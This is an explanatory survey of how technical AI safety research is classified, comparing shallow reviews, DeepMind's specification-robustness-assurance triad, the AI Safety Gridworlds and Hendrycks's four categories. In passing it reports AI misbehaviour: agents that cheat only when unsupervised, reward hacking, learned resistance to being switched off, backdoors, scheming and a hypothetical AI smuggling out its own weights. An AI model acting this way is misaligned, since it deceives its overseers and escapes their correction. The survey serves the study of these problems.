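# Classification schemes for technical AI safety research

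## What a classification scheme is and how AI safety research uses one

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work meant to keep AI systems from doing serious unintended harm. It includes experiments on trained models, mathematics about how agents behave, tools for examining the inside of a neural network, and tests that developers run before a release. People have sorted this work into categories in many ways to get an overview of it. A *classification scheme* is a set of categories together with a rule for assigning things to them. The choice of scheme has practical effects because students and funders usually encounter a piece of research alongside other work in its category.

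### One study, several places

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained software agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent receives a reward for success and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Some agents then went through a second stage of training with a different object as the goal. Brown and Young put 108 of these agents into 276 unfamiliar environments, each containing two objects, and recorded which object the agents reached first. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, which tended to depend more on shape than on colour, and preferences learned in the first stage often persisted after the second.

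The maze study could be classified under robustness, the study of whether systems keep working when conditions change, alongside work on detecting unusual inputs and adapting models to new data. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe systems that stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal there. Their abstract calls this "a specific form of robustness failure", but it opens by placing the problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with systems that pursue unintended goals. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, also treats changed conditions as an alignment topic, though mainly where a system's objectives, rather than its skills, fail to carry over. Classified under alignment, the maze study would be grouped with work on reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) and deceptive alignment (a system feigning good behaviour).

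Evaluation is a third possible category for the maze study. The British government's AI Security Institute places agents that learn to act differently after training, along with agents that hide their abilities, under *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*. The maze study would then be grouped near *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which examines a language model navigating a grid. The same kind of failure could also fit under the institute's *Learning Theory* heading, which covers models that do well in training and act unsafely elsewhere.

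The study can also be classified under a threat model, an account of how an AI system would come to cause harm, from cause to outcome. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treated earlier experiments of this kind as evidence on whether AI systems might seek power against human wishes, and judged that evidence weak at the time. Under this classification, the maze study matters for what it implies about a possible catastrophe.

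The name for this problem has also changed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to fetch a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran to the end and ignored it. They first called this "objective robustness failure" and later "goal misgeneralization". Each of these classifications is valid because each answers a different question about the same work: what breaks, whose intentions go unmet, what the researchers did, or what harm might follow.

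### Who sorts the field, and where they draw its border

Survey writers use a classification scheme to divide their material into chapters, course designers use one to decide what to teach first, and funders use one to list the areas in which they want proposals. Open Philanthropy (2025), a grant-making foundation, invited proposals in 21 research areas and planned to spend roughly $40 million. Others use a scheme to count the people working in each area. In the first edition of an annual "shallow review" of the field in 2023, Gavin estimated how many full-time workers each line of research had, including 4 people studying how language models interact, perhaps 80 trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and about 1,000 training models to give better outputs.

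Anyone counting AI safety research must first decide what belongs to the field. *How we define AI safety tools* gives the definition that the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, uses for its statistics. The definition covers work on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with minimal side effects, which includes explainability and undesired bias but excludes most research on privacy. ETO concedes that no objective definition exists and asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is narrower. It covers work meant to stop future systems from having large unintended effects, and it excludes deliberate misuse.

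Different definitions of safety can produce very different counts. *Whose Safety?* (2026) re-examines 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled "safety" using a keyword list and a language model. Under its own definitions, 27.3% of them are safety papers, 31.0% reliability, 32.1% general machine learning and 9.6% ethics. That makes about 514 safety papers, or about 1,097 if reliability counts as safety.

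### The vocabulary

An *item* is the thing a scheme sorts. Brown and Young's paper is an item, but another scheme might sort projects, organisations or hours of working time. If a researcher writes six papers in a year, a headcount includes one item, the researcher, while a bibliography includes six, the papers. Many overviews of AI safety sort *research agendas*, lines of work that span several papers or groups and share aims or methods. Agendas don't have clear boundaries. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* (2025) calls their relation to papers and organisations "messy", and notes that some have recognisable leaders while others are enormous and leaderless.

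A *principle of division* is the single question whose answers separate the categories. *Principles of division*, a library-science reference entry, gives the example of historical literature, which a librarian can sort by place, by person or by period. Categories can overlap when someone uses several questions at once. Frické's *Logical division* (2016) describes how the London Education Classification divided learners into teenagers, adults, older people, parents and housewives. These categories mix age, family and occupation, so many people fit two or three of them.

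Categories are *mutually exclusive* when no item belongs to more than one of them, and *exhaustive* when every item belongs to at least one. A scheme with both properties is a *partition*, which puts every item in exactly one category. In symbols, categories C₁, …, Cₖ partition a set of items S if Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ = ∅ for every i ≠ j, and C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ = S. For example, sorting papers by year of first publication partitions them. A partition is useful because the sizes of its categories add up to the size of S. If ten papers instead go into two categories with seven and five members, because two papers belong to both, the sizes add up to twelve. Dividing seven by twelve gives 58%, but the larger category holds 70% of the papers.

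An author can always make a scheme exhaustive by adding a *residual category* for whatever fits nowhere else. Frické's example divides vertebrates into mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and "everything else". The 2025 shallow review has "Other interpretability" and "Other evals" ("evals" are tests of what a model can do or tends to do). Readers learn little about what is in such a category, except that it did not fit elsewhere.

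In a *hierarchy*, broad categories contain narrower ones. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts system evaluations, loss-of-control risk and three other topics under the top-level heading "Risk Assessment". *Granularity* is how finely a scheme divides its subject. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) splits tests of AI systems into twelve kinds, from self-replication (3 papers) to assorted attacks on current models (57 papers). Its residual category holds 20 of the 183 listings. A coarser scheme could put all 183 under a single heading.

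*Tags* are labels, and an item can have none, one or several. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) re-sorts the review's agendas by the difficulty each might help with. It tags 24 agendas with the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 with corrigibility, meaning an AI system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown. A *facet* is one of several independent ways of dividing the same items. Facets are more systematic than tags because every item is classified under each one. Frické gives the example of a jeweller who sorts rings by price and also by gemstone, so a ring can be both "expensive" and "diamond". The maze study could likewise be classified as "experimental" by method and "reinforcement learning" by type of system. Librarians build whole schemes out of facets, which is called faceted classification.

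### Why most schemes overlap and leave gaps

Most schemes in AI safety are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and their authors tend to acknowledge this. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, warns that its categories overlap because the research areas do. It lists goal misgeneralization under alignment and "(mis)generalization" under robustness. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's strategy under four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) but state that "this is not a categorization". They imagine a case involving both misuse and misalignment, in which a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained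 model.

In cases like this, the things being classified overlap, and changing the categories would not help much. In other cases, the categories themselves cause the overlap. The shallow review's twelve kinds of evals include one for deception and another for scheming, though the review defines scheming as a form of deception. Frické quotes an old logic textbook on the same mistake, using the example of dividing magazines into scientific, literary and mathematical when mathematical magazines are already scientific.

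Gaps in a scheme have several causes. Some are deliberate, like the exclusion of misuse. Others arise because some work is easier to find. The shallow review, by its own account, mostly captures work that people can already write up as a paper. Other work is missing because it is too new. No one drawing up a scheme in 2023 could have planned a category for emergent misalignment, the discovery that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in general. The 2025 review lists 17 outputs on it.

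Classification schemes outside AI safety also fall short of the ideal. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification in medicine, nursing and apartheid-era South Africa, Bowker and Star (1999) say an ideal system has consistent principles, mutually exclusive categories and complete coverage. They found no working system that met all three requirements and doubted that one could exist. They counted at least four different principles in the International Classification of Diseases. Frické is more optimistic about categories that people invent for a purpose, such as bands of taxable income, because the designer can make them meet the requirements.

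The designer of a safety taxonomy can similarly assign each paper only by its main contribution, as Roytburg and Miller did, so that the category counts add up to the total number of papers. But the maze study would then appear in only one category, and a reader who looked in any of the other plausible ones would not find it. This method therefore suits a scheme meant for counting papers better than one meant for searching them.

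### Describing, decomposing and setting priorities

A list of categories alone does not show what its author claims for it. A *descriptive* scheme records what people are doing. In 2023, Gavin gave the reason for making one, which is that nobody can improve an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. The 2025 edition's section on "model psychology" includes a note that it covers what people "happen to be doing, rather than a normative taxonomy". Such a scheme fails if it omits or misfiles work, and it goes out of date quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, the review replaced its top-level split between "control" and "understanding" with one between "black-box" and "white-box" work. The new split is roughly between studying a model from its behaviour and studying it from its internals.

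A *problem-decomposing* scheme divides a problem into parts whose solutions would together solve the whole. UK AISI's alignment team does this by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and looking for steps that no existing research can support. The scheme is incomplete if anything would still be missing after every part succeeded. An empty category may be the most useful one in such a scheme, because it marks necessary work that nobody is doing. In a scheme that only describes, empty categories are clutter, and Frické notes that Aristotle did not allow them.

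A *priority-setting* scheme ranks research areas or selects among them. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) covers 21 research areas and marks the foundation's favourites with a star and topics that face a high bar for funding with a dagger. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts rate areas from a list of 105 for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy. A priority-setting scheme is wrong if money spent on the areas it favours would do more good elsewhere.

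Open Philanthropy groups five areas under adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them: jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, control evaluations, backdoors and other stress tests, alternatives to adversarial training, and robust unlearning. Read as a description, the list means that researchers in this subfield work on these five things, which anyone could check against a year's papers. Read as a decomposition, it means that success in all five would make AI systems safe from attackers, which is false because a thief could still steal the model's weights. It is unfair to fault the list for this omission, though, because Open Philanthropy was saying what it wanted to fund, and the omission shows only that it was not asking for work on model theft there. Only this third reading explains why the first four areas have stars and robust unlearning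 does not.

Confusion between these claims is common enough that authors try to prevent it. UK AISI warns applicants that a longer entry in its list of research areas does not mean the area is more important. The Berkeley taxonomy has a similar note, which adds that the level of detail mostly reflects the author's familiarity with a topic. Some documents also make more than one claim. Shah, Irpan and colleagues divide the defence against misalignment into training a well-behaved model and containing a badly behaved one. They also make a judgement of priority when they leave AI mistakes out of scope, partly because they think severe harm from mistakes is much less likely.

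Three questions help in assessing any scheme, whatever its author claims for it. The first is what principle it divides by, and whether it keeps to that principle. The Berkeley taxonomy's stated principle is to divide by research areas, "not threat models or model lifecycle stages". The second is which items are hard to place, since awkward cases like the maze study reveal more about the rule than easy ones do. The third is what the scheme shows and what it hides. Bowker and Star hold that every category favours some point of view and silences another, and that this is unavoidable and not bad in itself. For example, an engineer worried about changing inputs will find the maze study under robustness, but someone weighing the evidence on whether AI systems might seize power probably won't look there.

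## Specification, robustness and assurance

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published a blog post that sorted technical safety problems into three categories: specification, robustness and assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, the announcement of a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adopts these categories and defines each one. Specification means defining a system's purpose. Robustness means designing the system to withstand perturbations, such as unfamiliar surroundings or hostile inputs. Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does, before and during operation.

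### What goes in each category

Ortega and colleagues distinguish three versions of a system's objective. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wishes for, the *design specification* is what the designer writes down, and the *revealed specification* is what an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a series of briefs for policymakers, gives the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally, it would do this promptly without breaking anything. The designer might write a formula that rewards keeping clear of other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. The robot may then do something that fits the formula but isn't what the designer wanted. In the 2018 post, a mismatch between the ideal and design specifications is a *design* problem, and a mismatch between the design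 and revealed specifications is an *emergent* problem.

Reward hacking belongs under specification. In one boat-racing video game, a program learned to loop endlessly in a harbour collecting points, repeatedly setting its boat on fire, instead of finishing the race. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare this to a student who copies someone else's homework because the reward is for good answers. The workshop also lists side effects and fairness under specification. Rudner and Toner's example of a fairness problem is a tool Amazon developed to rate job applicants. Its training led it to favour people who resembled past hires, and it marked down CVs containing words such as "women's".

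Robustness covers distributional shift (conditions that differ from those in training), adversarial inputs (inputs an attacker designs to cause a failure) and unsafe exploration (harm a system does while trying things out). The workshop adds verification (proving that a system has some property). Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems* reports that robustness in the 2018 post includes both prevention and recovery, so a robust system should avoid failures where it can and otherwise degrade gracefully.

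The post divides assurance into monitoring and enforcement. *Monitoring* means inspecting a system to analyse and predict its behaviour, and includes interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. *Enforcement* means building mechanisms that restrict behaviour, and includes interruptibility, people's ability to stop a system that might otherwise learn to avoid being stopped. The workshop adds privacy, because a trained model can leak information about people in its training data.

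### Where the line between specification and robustness comes from

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016; first appeared in 2015) lists four research areas: verification, validity, security and control. It borrows the distinction between verification ("Did I build the system right?") and validity ("Did I build the right system?") from software engineering. Security concerns manipulation by outsiders, and control concerns whether people can still fix a system once it is running. Some of this vocabulary still appears in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which has a heading for "Specification & Validation".

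Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system can be harmful despite such a proof, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible can satisfy ψ by dumping its container and cleaning up the same dirt again. In the triad, a false φ would be a robustness problem and a wrong ψ would be a specification problem. Russell and colleagues put both under validity.

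Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, separated them. Their subject is accidents, in which a designer had some task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They sort accidents "according to where in the process things went wrong", and illustrate each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **The designer chose the wrong objective.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect), or disables its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
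- **The designer can judge the right behaviour, but checking is too expensive to do often.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask about every object. This is the problem of *scalable oversight*.
- **The objective is right, but the system learns badly from it.** The robot tries pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or uses its office habits on a factory floor (distributional shift).

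An accident can be placed in the first or third group by asking whether the harm would remain if the system learned perfectly. A wrong objective would still lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", while a system with the right objective and perfect beliefs would behave correctly.

### A formal test, and one gridworld worked through

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned this distinction into a definition in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A gridworld is a small board, here at most ten cells by ten, on which a software agent moves one cell at a time. Each environment has a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a performance function R\*, which it doesn't. R\* scores the agent by what the designers want, including safety. An environment poses a specification problem if R and R\* differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical.

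In the "absent supervisor" environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A shortcut crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and only then does the agent lose 30 points for stepping on the tile. The agent can tell whether the supervisor is present. The designers want it to take the long way round every time, so R\* subtracts 30 points for stepping on the tile in every episode.

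Suppose, for illustration, that the shortcut takes 5 steps and the long way 9. The long way then scores 50 − 9 = 41 on both functions. The shortcut scores 50 − 5 − 30 = 15 on both when the supervisor is watching. When nobody is watching, it scores 45 on R and 15 on R\*. Averaging over the two equally likely kinds of episode gives:

| What the agent does | Average reward (R) | Average performance (R\*) |
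|---|---|---|
| Always takes the long way | 41 | 41 |
| Takes the shortcut only when unsupervised | 43 | 28 |
| Always takes the shortcut | 30 | 15 |

The behaviour that is best under one function is not best under the other, so this is a specification problem. An agent that is good at maximising reward will cheat when alone, as did both learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested.

In "lava world", by contrast, R and R\* are the same, so the agent is judged by the same measure it trained on. The agent learns to cross a bridge over lava, and the designers then move the bridge by one cell. After a million training steps, the two algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the altered world, sometimes because they ran straight into the lava.

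The test is precise because it depends only on how the designers wrote the two functions. If they had subtracted 30 points for the yellow tile in every episode, they would have removed the specification problem before training any agent. But as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, outside a gridworld R\* exists only implicitly, in what the designer wishes for.

Even within the gridworlds, the "island navigation" environment fits the classification awkwardly. A robot must reach a goal without touching water, including while it is still learning. Leike and colleagues class this as a robustness problem because the functions R and R\* are equal. Yet neither function scores the whole of training, so neither fully captures the requirement to avoid water while learning, and they had to count the robot's steps into the water separately. Both algorithms eventually solved the task, but each stepped into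 the water more than 100 times first.

Leike and colleagues take their definition to suggest that specification should be a higher priority than robustness. An agent collects more reward as it becomes more robust, so it has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, but a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to repair the fault. DeepMind's agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) fits that view, since it proposes to learn what users intend from data and so avoid specification problems in practice. The argument about incentives, however, assumes that the agent is pursuing its reward.

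### Hard cases

The coin-collecting agent of Langosco and colleagues, which ran to the end of the level after they moved the coin, breaks that assumption. Its reward was for the coin, and the coin was what its designers wanted. By the gridworld test R equals R\*, which makes this a robustness problem. It also fits the third group of Amodei and colleagues, since the training levels never separated "get the coin" from "go to the end". But in the terms of the 2018 post, the revealed specification differs from the design specification, which makes it an emergent specification problem. (Later writers treat such cases under "inner alignment".)

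The same difficulty arises with *any* failure of robustness, because every such failure produces behaviour that doesn't match the written objective. The lava-world agent's revealed specification, for example, also differs from its design specification. Read literally, the three levels make specification so broad that it includes most of robustness, and only the gridworld test separates the two. The triad therefore contains two definitions of specification, which give the same classification for reward hacking but different ones for the coin case.

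Another reason interpretability is hard to place is that it serves several purposes. The workshop puts it under assurance, but describes its purpose as finding out whether a system "is well specified and robust", which makes it a tool for the other two categories. In their brief on interpretability, Rudner and Toner call it a means to enable assurance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reviews attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks and finds benefits for understanding, control and alignment. Shah and colleagues use interpretability to strengthen other defences, including monitoring.

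Getting models to report how sure they are also serves more than one category. When a well-calibrated model reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. According to CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"*, good calibration can reduce people's overreliance on a model and harmful actions in unusual circumstances. The first benefit belongs to assurance and the second to robustness.

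These cases raise a doubt about whether assurance is the same sort of category as its neighbours. A wrong objective can cause harm, and so can brittleness. A lack of monitoring doesn't make a system misbehave; it means that nobody notices or steps in. Much of assurance is therefore an activity that people apply to the other two problems. Interruptibility is an exception, because an agent that learns to disable its off switch has a fault of its own. Leike and colleagues had in fact classed that fault as specification, one year before the DeepMind post moved it to assurance. Several other topics have moved too:

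| Topic | Amodei and colleagues | Leike and colleagues | 2018 post and workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | Right objective, poor learning | Robustness | Robustness |
| Adversaries | Outside the scheme ("security") | Robustness | Robustness |
| Interruption | Mentioned under side effects | Specification | Assurance |
| Scalable oversight | A group of its own | Left out | Not listed |
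| Interpretability | Outside ("transparency") | Left out | Assurance |
| Fairness | Outside | Not mentioned | Specification |
| Privacy | Outside | Not mentioned | Assurance |

The assurance category included topics that the earlier schemes had set aside. The scheme dropped scalable oversight, although that topic would fit fairly easily under specification or assurance.

### The triad in policy writing

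The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, publishes the "Key Concepts" briefs. In its overview, CSET says that robustness keeps a system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, assurance seeks to establish that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system, and specification aims to make its behaviour match the designer's intentions. Later briefs cover the categories one at a time, and CSET uses adversarial examples to introduce robustness.

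CSET's definitions differ slightly from DeepMind's. Its definition of assurance mentions understanding a system but not controlling it. Its definition of specification is broader, because behaviour can depart from the designer's intentions for any number of reasons, and it clearly covers the coin agent's failure. CSET's later *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, which looked for safety research among computed clusters of papers, searched for "interpretability" and "reward learning" in place of assurance and specification. It credits the DeepMind post for the breakdown and warns that it isn't exhaustive.

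The triad probably appeals to readers outside the field mainly because it follows a system from intention to behaviour to checking. Rudner and Toner turn the first stage into two questions an official could ask about any planned use of machine learning: what objective has someone specified, and what perverse behaviour could optimising it encourage? They apply the same idea to people. Managers who want staff to understand a topic may require them to attend a yearly training session, which the staff then sit through and mostly ignore.

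### Whose intention, and what else is missing

All three stages presuppose a well-meaning designer. Rudner and Toner acknowledge that a well-specified system can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. Misuse therefore has no natural place in the triad, except where an attacker tampers with someone else's system. Amodei and colleagues made the same distinction, classing an attempt to fool a face-recognition system as "security" and a criminal's own hacking program as "abuse". Harm that arises among many systems is also hard to place, since each system could be well specified and robust by itself. Leike and colleagues left out multi-agent problems because they were difficult to build as gridworlds, not because they thought them unimportant. The list that O'Brien and colleagues put to experts has a separate category for securing AI hardware and infrastructure, which also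 has no obvious place in the triad.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object to the framing itself. They compare three of the five problems from 2016 with real failures. Their example for safe exploration is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but "rarely did so", according to the US accident investigators, who blamed an inadequate safety culture. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the system at any moment, as interruptibility requires, but had come to rely on it too much to react. In both cases the safety feature worked technically, but people didn't use it.

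Their example for side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. The case shows a gap in the gridworld test, because the formula doesn't specify whose wishes R\* stands for. The contest was well specified if R\* stands for what Netflix wanted, since recommendations improved, but badly specified if it stands for what the subscribers wanted.

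Raji and Dobbe chose a handful of cases to match the definitions, so their paper can't show how often organisational failures outweigh technical ones. They also accept that the existing vocabulary captures some of what went wrong. Their example for "scalable oversight", IBM's cancer adviser Watson, looks fairly technical. Watson had been trained on guidelines and journal articles instead of patient records, and its advice didn't change when a new drug proved dramatically effective, because the results included only four lung-cancer patients.

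One reply is that a technical scheme may limit its scope. Amodei and colleagues said in advance that they were writing about accidents, and that work on privacy, fairness, abuse and policy was also urgent. CSET says that training operators deserves substantial attention but is outside the scope of its overview. This seems right as a defence of a scheme for describing research, since better pedestrian detection is worth studying regardless of how Uber's managers acted.

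The triad of specification, robustness and assurance is harder to defend as a list of what safety requires. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety belongs to a whole system of people, rules and machines, while reliability can belong to a model alone. Neither guarantees the other. An accurate face-recognition system can reliably serve persecution, and aviation stays safe with imperfect weather forecasts because pilots train for surprises. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that organisations can improve safety but never fully achieve it, and recommends measures such as senior safety posts and honest self-examination after near misses. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, objects to arbitrary lines between kinds of harm prevention and favours judging each effort on its merits.

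The appeal to scope is also weaker for assurance than for specification or robustness, because DeepMind's 2018 definition of assurance includes monitoring and control *during operation*. In the Uber case, this was the responsibility of the operator, who was using a phone, and the managers, who rarely checked. Their failure therefore falls within the category, even though no research on interpretability or off switches would have corrected it.

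## Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed four categories of safety research for machine-learning (ML) researchers, each defined by how it deals with *hazards*, things with the potential to cause harm. Robustness means withstanding hazards, and monitoring means identifying them. Alignment means steering ML systems, and systemic safety means reducing hazards in the setting where people deploy a system.

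### Twelve problems

Robustness research addresses rare events and deliberate attacks. A driverless car may encounter a stop sign printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer, so Hendrycks and colleagues call for harsh tests that show where a system fails. Much research on attacks had studied tiny changes to images. Hendrycks and colleagues also want defences against visible and unforeseen attacks, because attackers don't always need to hide their changes from people. A malicious program, for example, only has to get past the detector.

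Monitoring covers three problems. The first is detecting anomalies, so that operators are warned about unusual situations and new kinds of misuse. The second is making outputs calibrated and honest, which helps people judge when to override a model. The third is finding hidden functions, which include *backdoors* (misbehaviour that an attacker has trained into a model) and abilities that the developers haven't noticed. Researchers could plant such functions themselves to test their detectors.

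The five alignment problems concern objectives:

- learning human values that are hard to measure, such as wellbeing
- turning that knowledge into action
- preventing *proxy gaming*, essentially another name for reward hacking
- clarifying what people should value, perhaps starting with a system that does well in a philosophy olympiad
- avoiding unintended consequences

Systemic safety uses ML to address dangers around AI systems. One problem is cyber defence, such as detecting intruders and repairing insecure code. The other is helping political leaders and military command centres make decisions by forecasting events and pointing out considerations they might miss.

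### Hazard analysis and layers of protection

The categories are based on hazard analysis, a part of safety engineering. A footnote in the paper defines risk as a hazard's prevalence, multiplied by people's exposure to it, multiplied by its harmful effect, and uses a wet floor as an example. If a corridor is wet on 20 days a year, 50 people cross it on each of those days, and 1 crossing in 500 causes an injury, there are 20 × 50 ÷ 500 = 2 injuries a year. A fan that halves the wet days would prevent one of them, as would warning signs that halve the crossings, or sturdier walkers who get hurt half as often. All three together would reduce the figure to 0.25 injuries a year.

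In the footnote, the fan represents systemic safety, the signs represent monitoring, and the sturdier walkers represent robustness. Alignment has no example, probably because a floor has no goals to align, but the footnote describes it as making systems "inherently less hazardous". Alignment therefore reduces the hazard within the AI system, while systemic safety reduces it in the system's surroundings. *Summary of ML Safety Course*, which covers a course that Hendrycks later developed, instead describes systemic safety as reducing risk in general.

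The terms of hazard analysis match the research categories only loosely in other places too. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer from the oil and gas industry objects that "exposure" should mean people's contact with a hazard, whereas monitoring exposes hazards in the sense of uncovering them. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, replied that an anomaly detector could stop people from using a system in dangerous situations. That works for anomaly detection, but finding a backdoor doesn't reduce anyone's contact with it until somebody acts on the discovery. "Vulnerability" also changes meaning, since it describes the person walking in the corridor example but the AI system in the research category. Hazard analysis gives a good reason to work on several categories at once, but it is less useful as a rule for sorting papers.

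Hendrycks and colleagues also use the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer of protection has holes and a hazard causes harm only by passing through all of them. If four layers each stopped 80% of hazards independently, 0.2⁴ = 0.16% would get through. If two layers always missed the same hazards, they would count as one, and 0.8% would get through. Independence is a strong assumption here, because the paper describes its four problems as interdependent and most of its proposals against proxy gaming come from robustness and monitoring.

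### Robustness has two meanings

The gridworlds paper by Leike and colleagues defines a robustness problem as a failure that occurs even though the written objective is right. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), by Hendrycks and a co-author, defines robustness as reducing vulnerability to hazards "from sources other than the model itself". Both definitions cover the stop sign on a shirt, but they differ on whether reward hacking counts as a robustness problem.

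Suppose a company trains one neural network to score answers by how much people would like them, then trains a second model to get high scores. The second model discovers a kind of nonsense that the first network overrates. Under the gridworld test, this is a specification problem and not a robustness problem, because the scores don't match what the designers want. Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose making the scoring network more robust, since the second model exploits its errors much as an attacker would. Conversely, the 2018 triad puts safe exploration under robustness, while Hendrycks and colleagues cite work on it under alignment, as a way to teach systems to respect constraints.

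Monitoring corresponds to the part of assurance that involves inspecting systems. The other part, enforcing restrictions on what a system can do, has no category of its own. Resistance to shutdown is classed as an alignment problem, in which a system has an unintended goal of self-preservation, though an anomaly detector may still trigger a fail-safe. Monitoring also covers malicious users, whom the triad largely left out. The scheme excludes privacy as a neighbouring field, although the ICLR workshop put it under assurance.

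Alignment covers most of what fell under specification. Other writers use the word much more broadly, sometimes for the whole field, but here it is only one of four categories because a system with good objectives can still cause harm, for example if attackers compromise the software it runs on. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* acknowledges that alignment has "varying definitions" and restricts it to hazards that come from models pursuing the wrong goals. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) borrows all four headings but treats alignment as a hard problem separate from the other three.

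Langosco and colleagues' study of a coin-collecting agent shows that the narrow meaning of alignment is hard to apply. The 2021 paper cites an earlier version of the study under robustness, in a passage on agents that competently do the wrong thing, such as booking a flight to the wrong city. Yet the agent was pursuing the wrong goal, which fits the course's definition of alignment. When a reader suggested adding the study to the course, the organisers put it under monitoring, with emergent behaviour, but said it probably belonged in a lecture they hadn't yet released.

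### Systemic safety

Systemic safety has no counterpart in the triad. It covers the risk that a reliable technology becomes dangerous because of the conditions around it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of nuclear weapons, which were reliable but became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstandings led to several close calls. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that the scheme is broader than that of Amodei and colleagues because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

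The category covers only part of those surroundings. It is limited to research that applies ML, because the paper's expected readers were technical ML researchers. The paper calls policy and governance work integral to safe deployment but doesn't cover it. The failings of Uber's managers would mostly fall outside this scheme too.

The oil and gas engineer objected that the category mixes two aims, protecting humanity from AI systems and protecting AI systems from bad actors. Woodside answered that thieves could steal a responsible developer's model and use it irresponsibly. That seems a sufficient reason to count the security of models as AI safety, but it doesn't justify including everything else in the category, such as using AI to protect a power grid from hackers. Forecasting tools for political leaders are even less directly related to AI safety, since they make AI safer only if better-informed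 leaders make better decisions about it.

In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author described the systemic safety section as "using AI for furthering longtermist or EA goals". (Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible.) The *Systemic Safety* section of the AI Safety Book, the website of Hendrycks's textbook, extends the category to AI tools against pandemics and disinformation. By contrast, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* uses "systemic safety" to mean running AI systems in secure environments on trustworthy software, which traditional methods could help to achieve. This meaning still covers work that makes AI safe, but the forecasting tools have no obvious place in it.

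The choice between these readings matters more now than in 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues found very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes defenders beginning to use frontier AI systems to find weaknesses across whole codebases. On the broad reading, all research on such tools is AI safety research.

### One list for two audiences

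Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that he and his co-authors had written for the ML research community, and that he wanted more than a third of that community to work on safety. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, the fifth post in the "Pragmatic AI Safety" series, presents the areas again for people worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In that post, Hendrycks and his co-author say that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

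They again list twelve areas, but not quite the same twelve:

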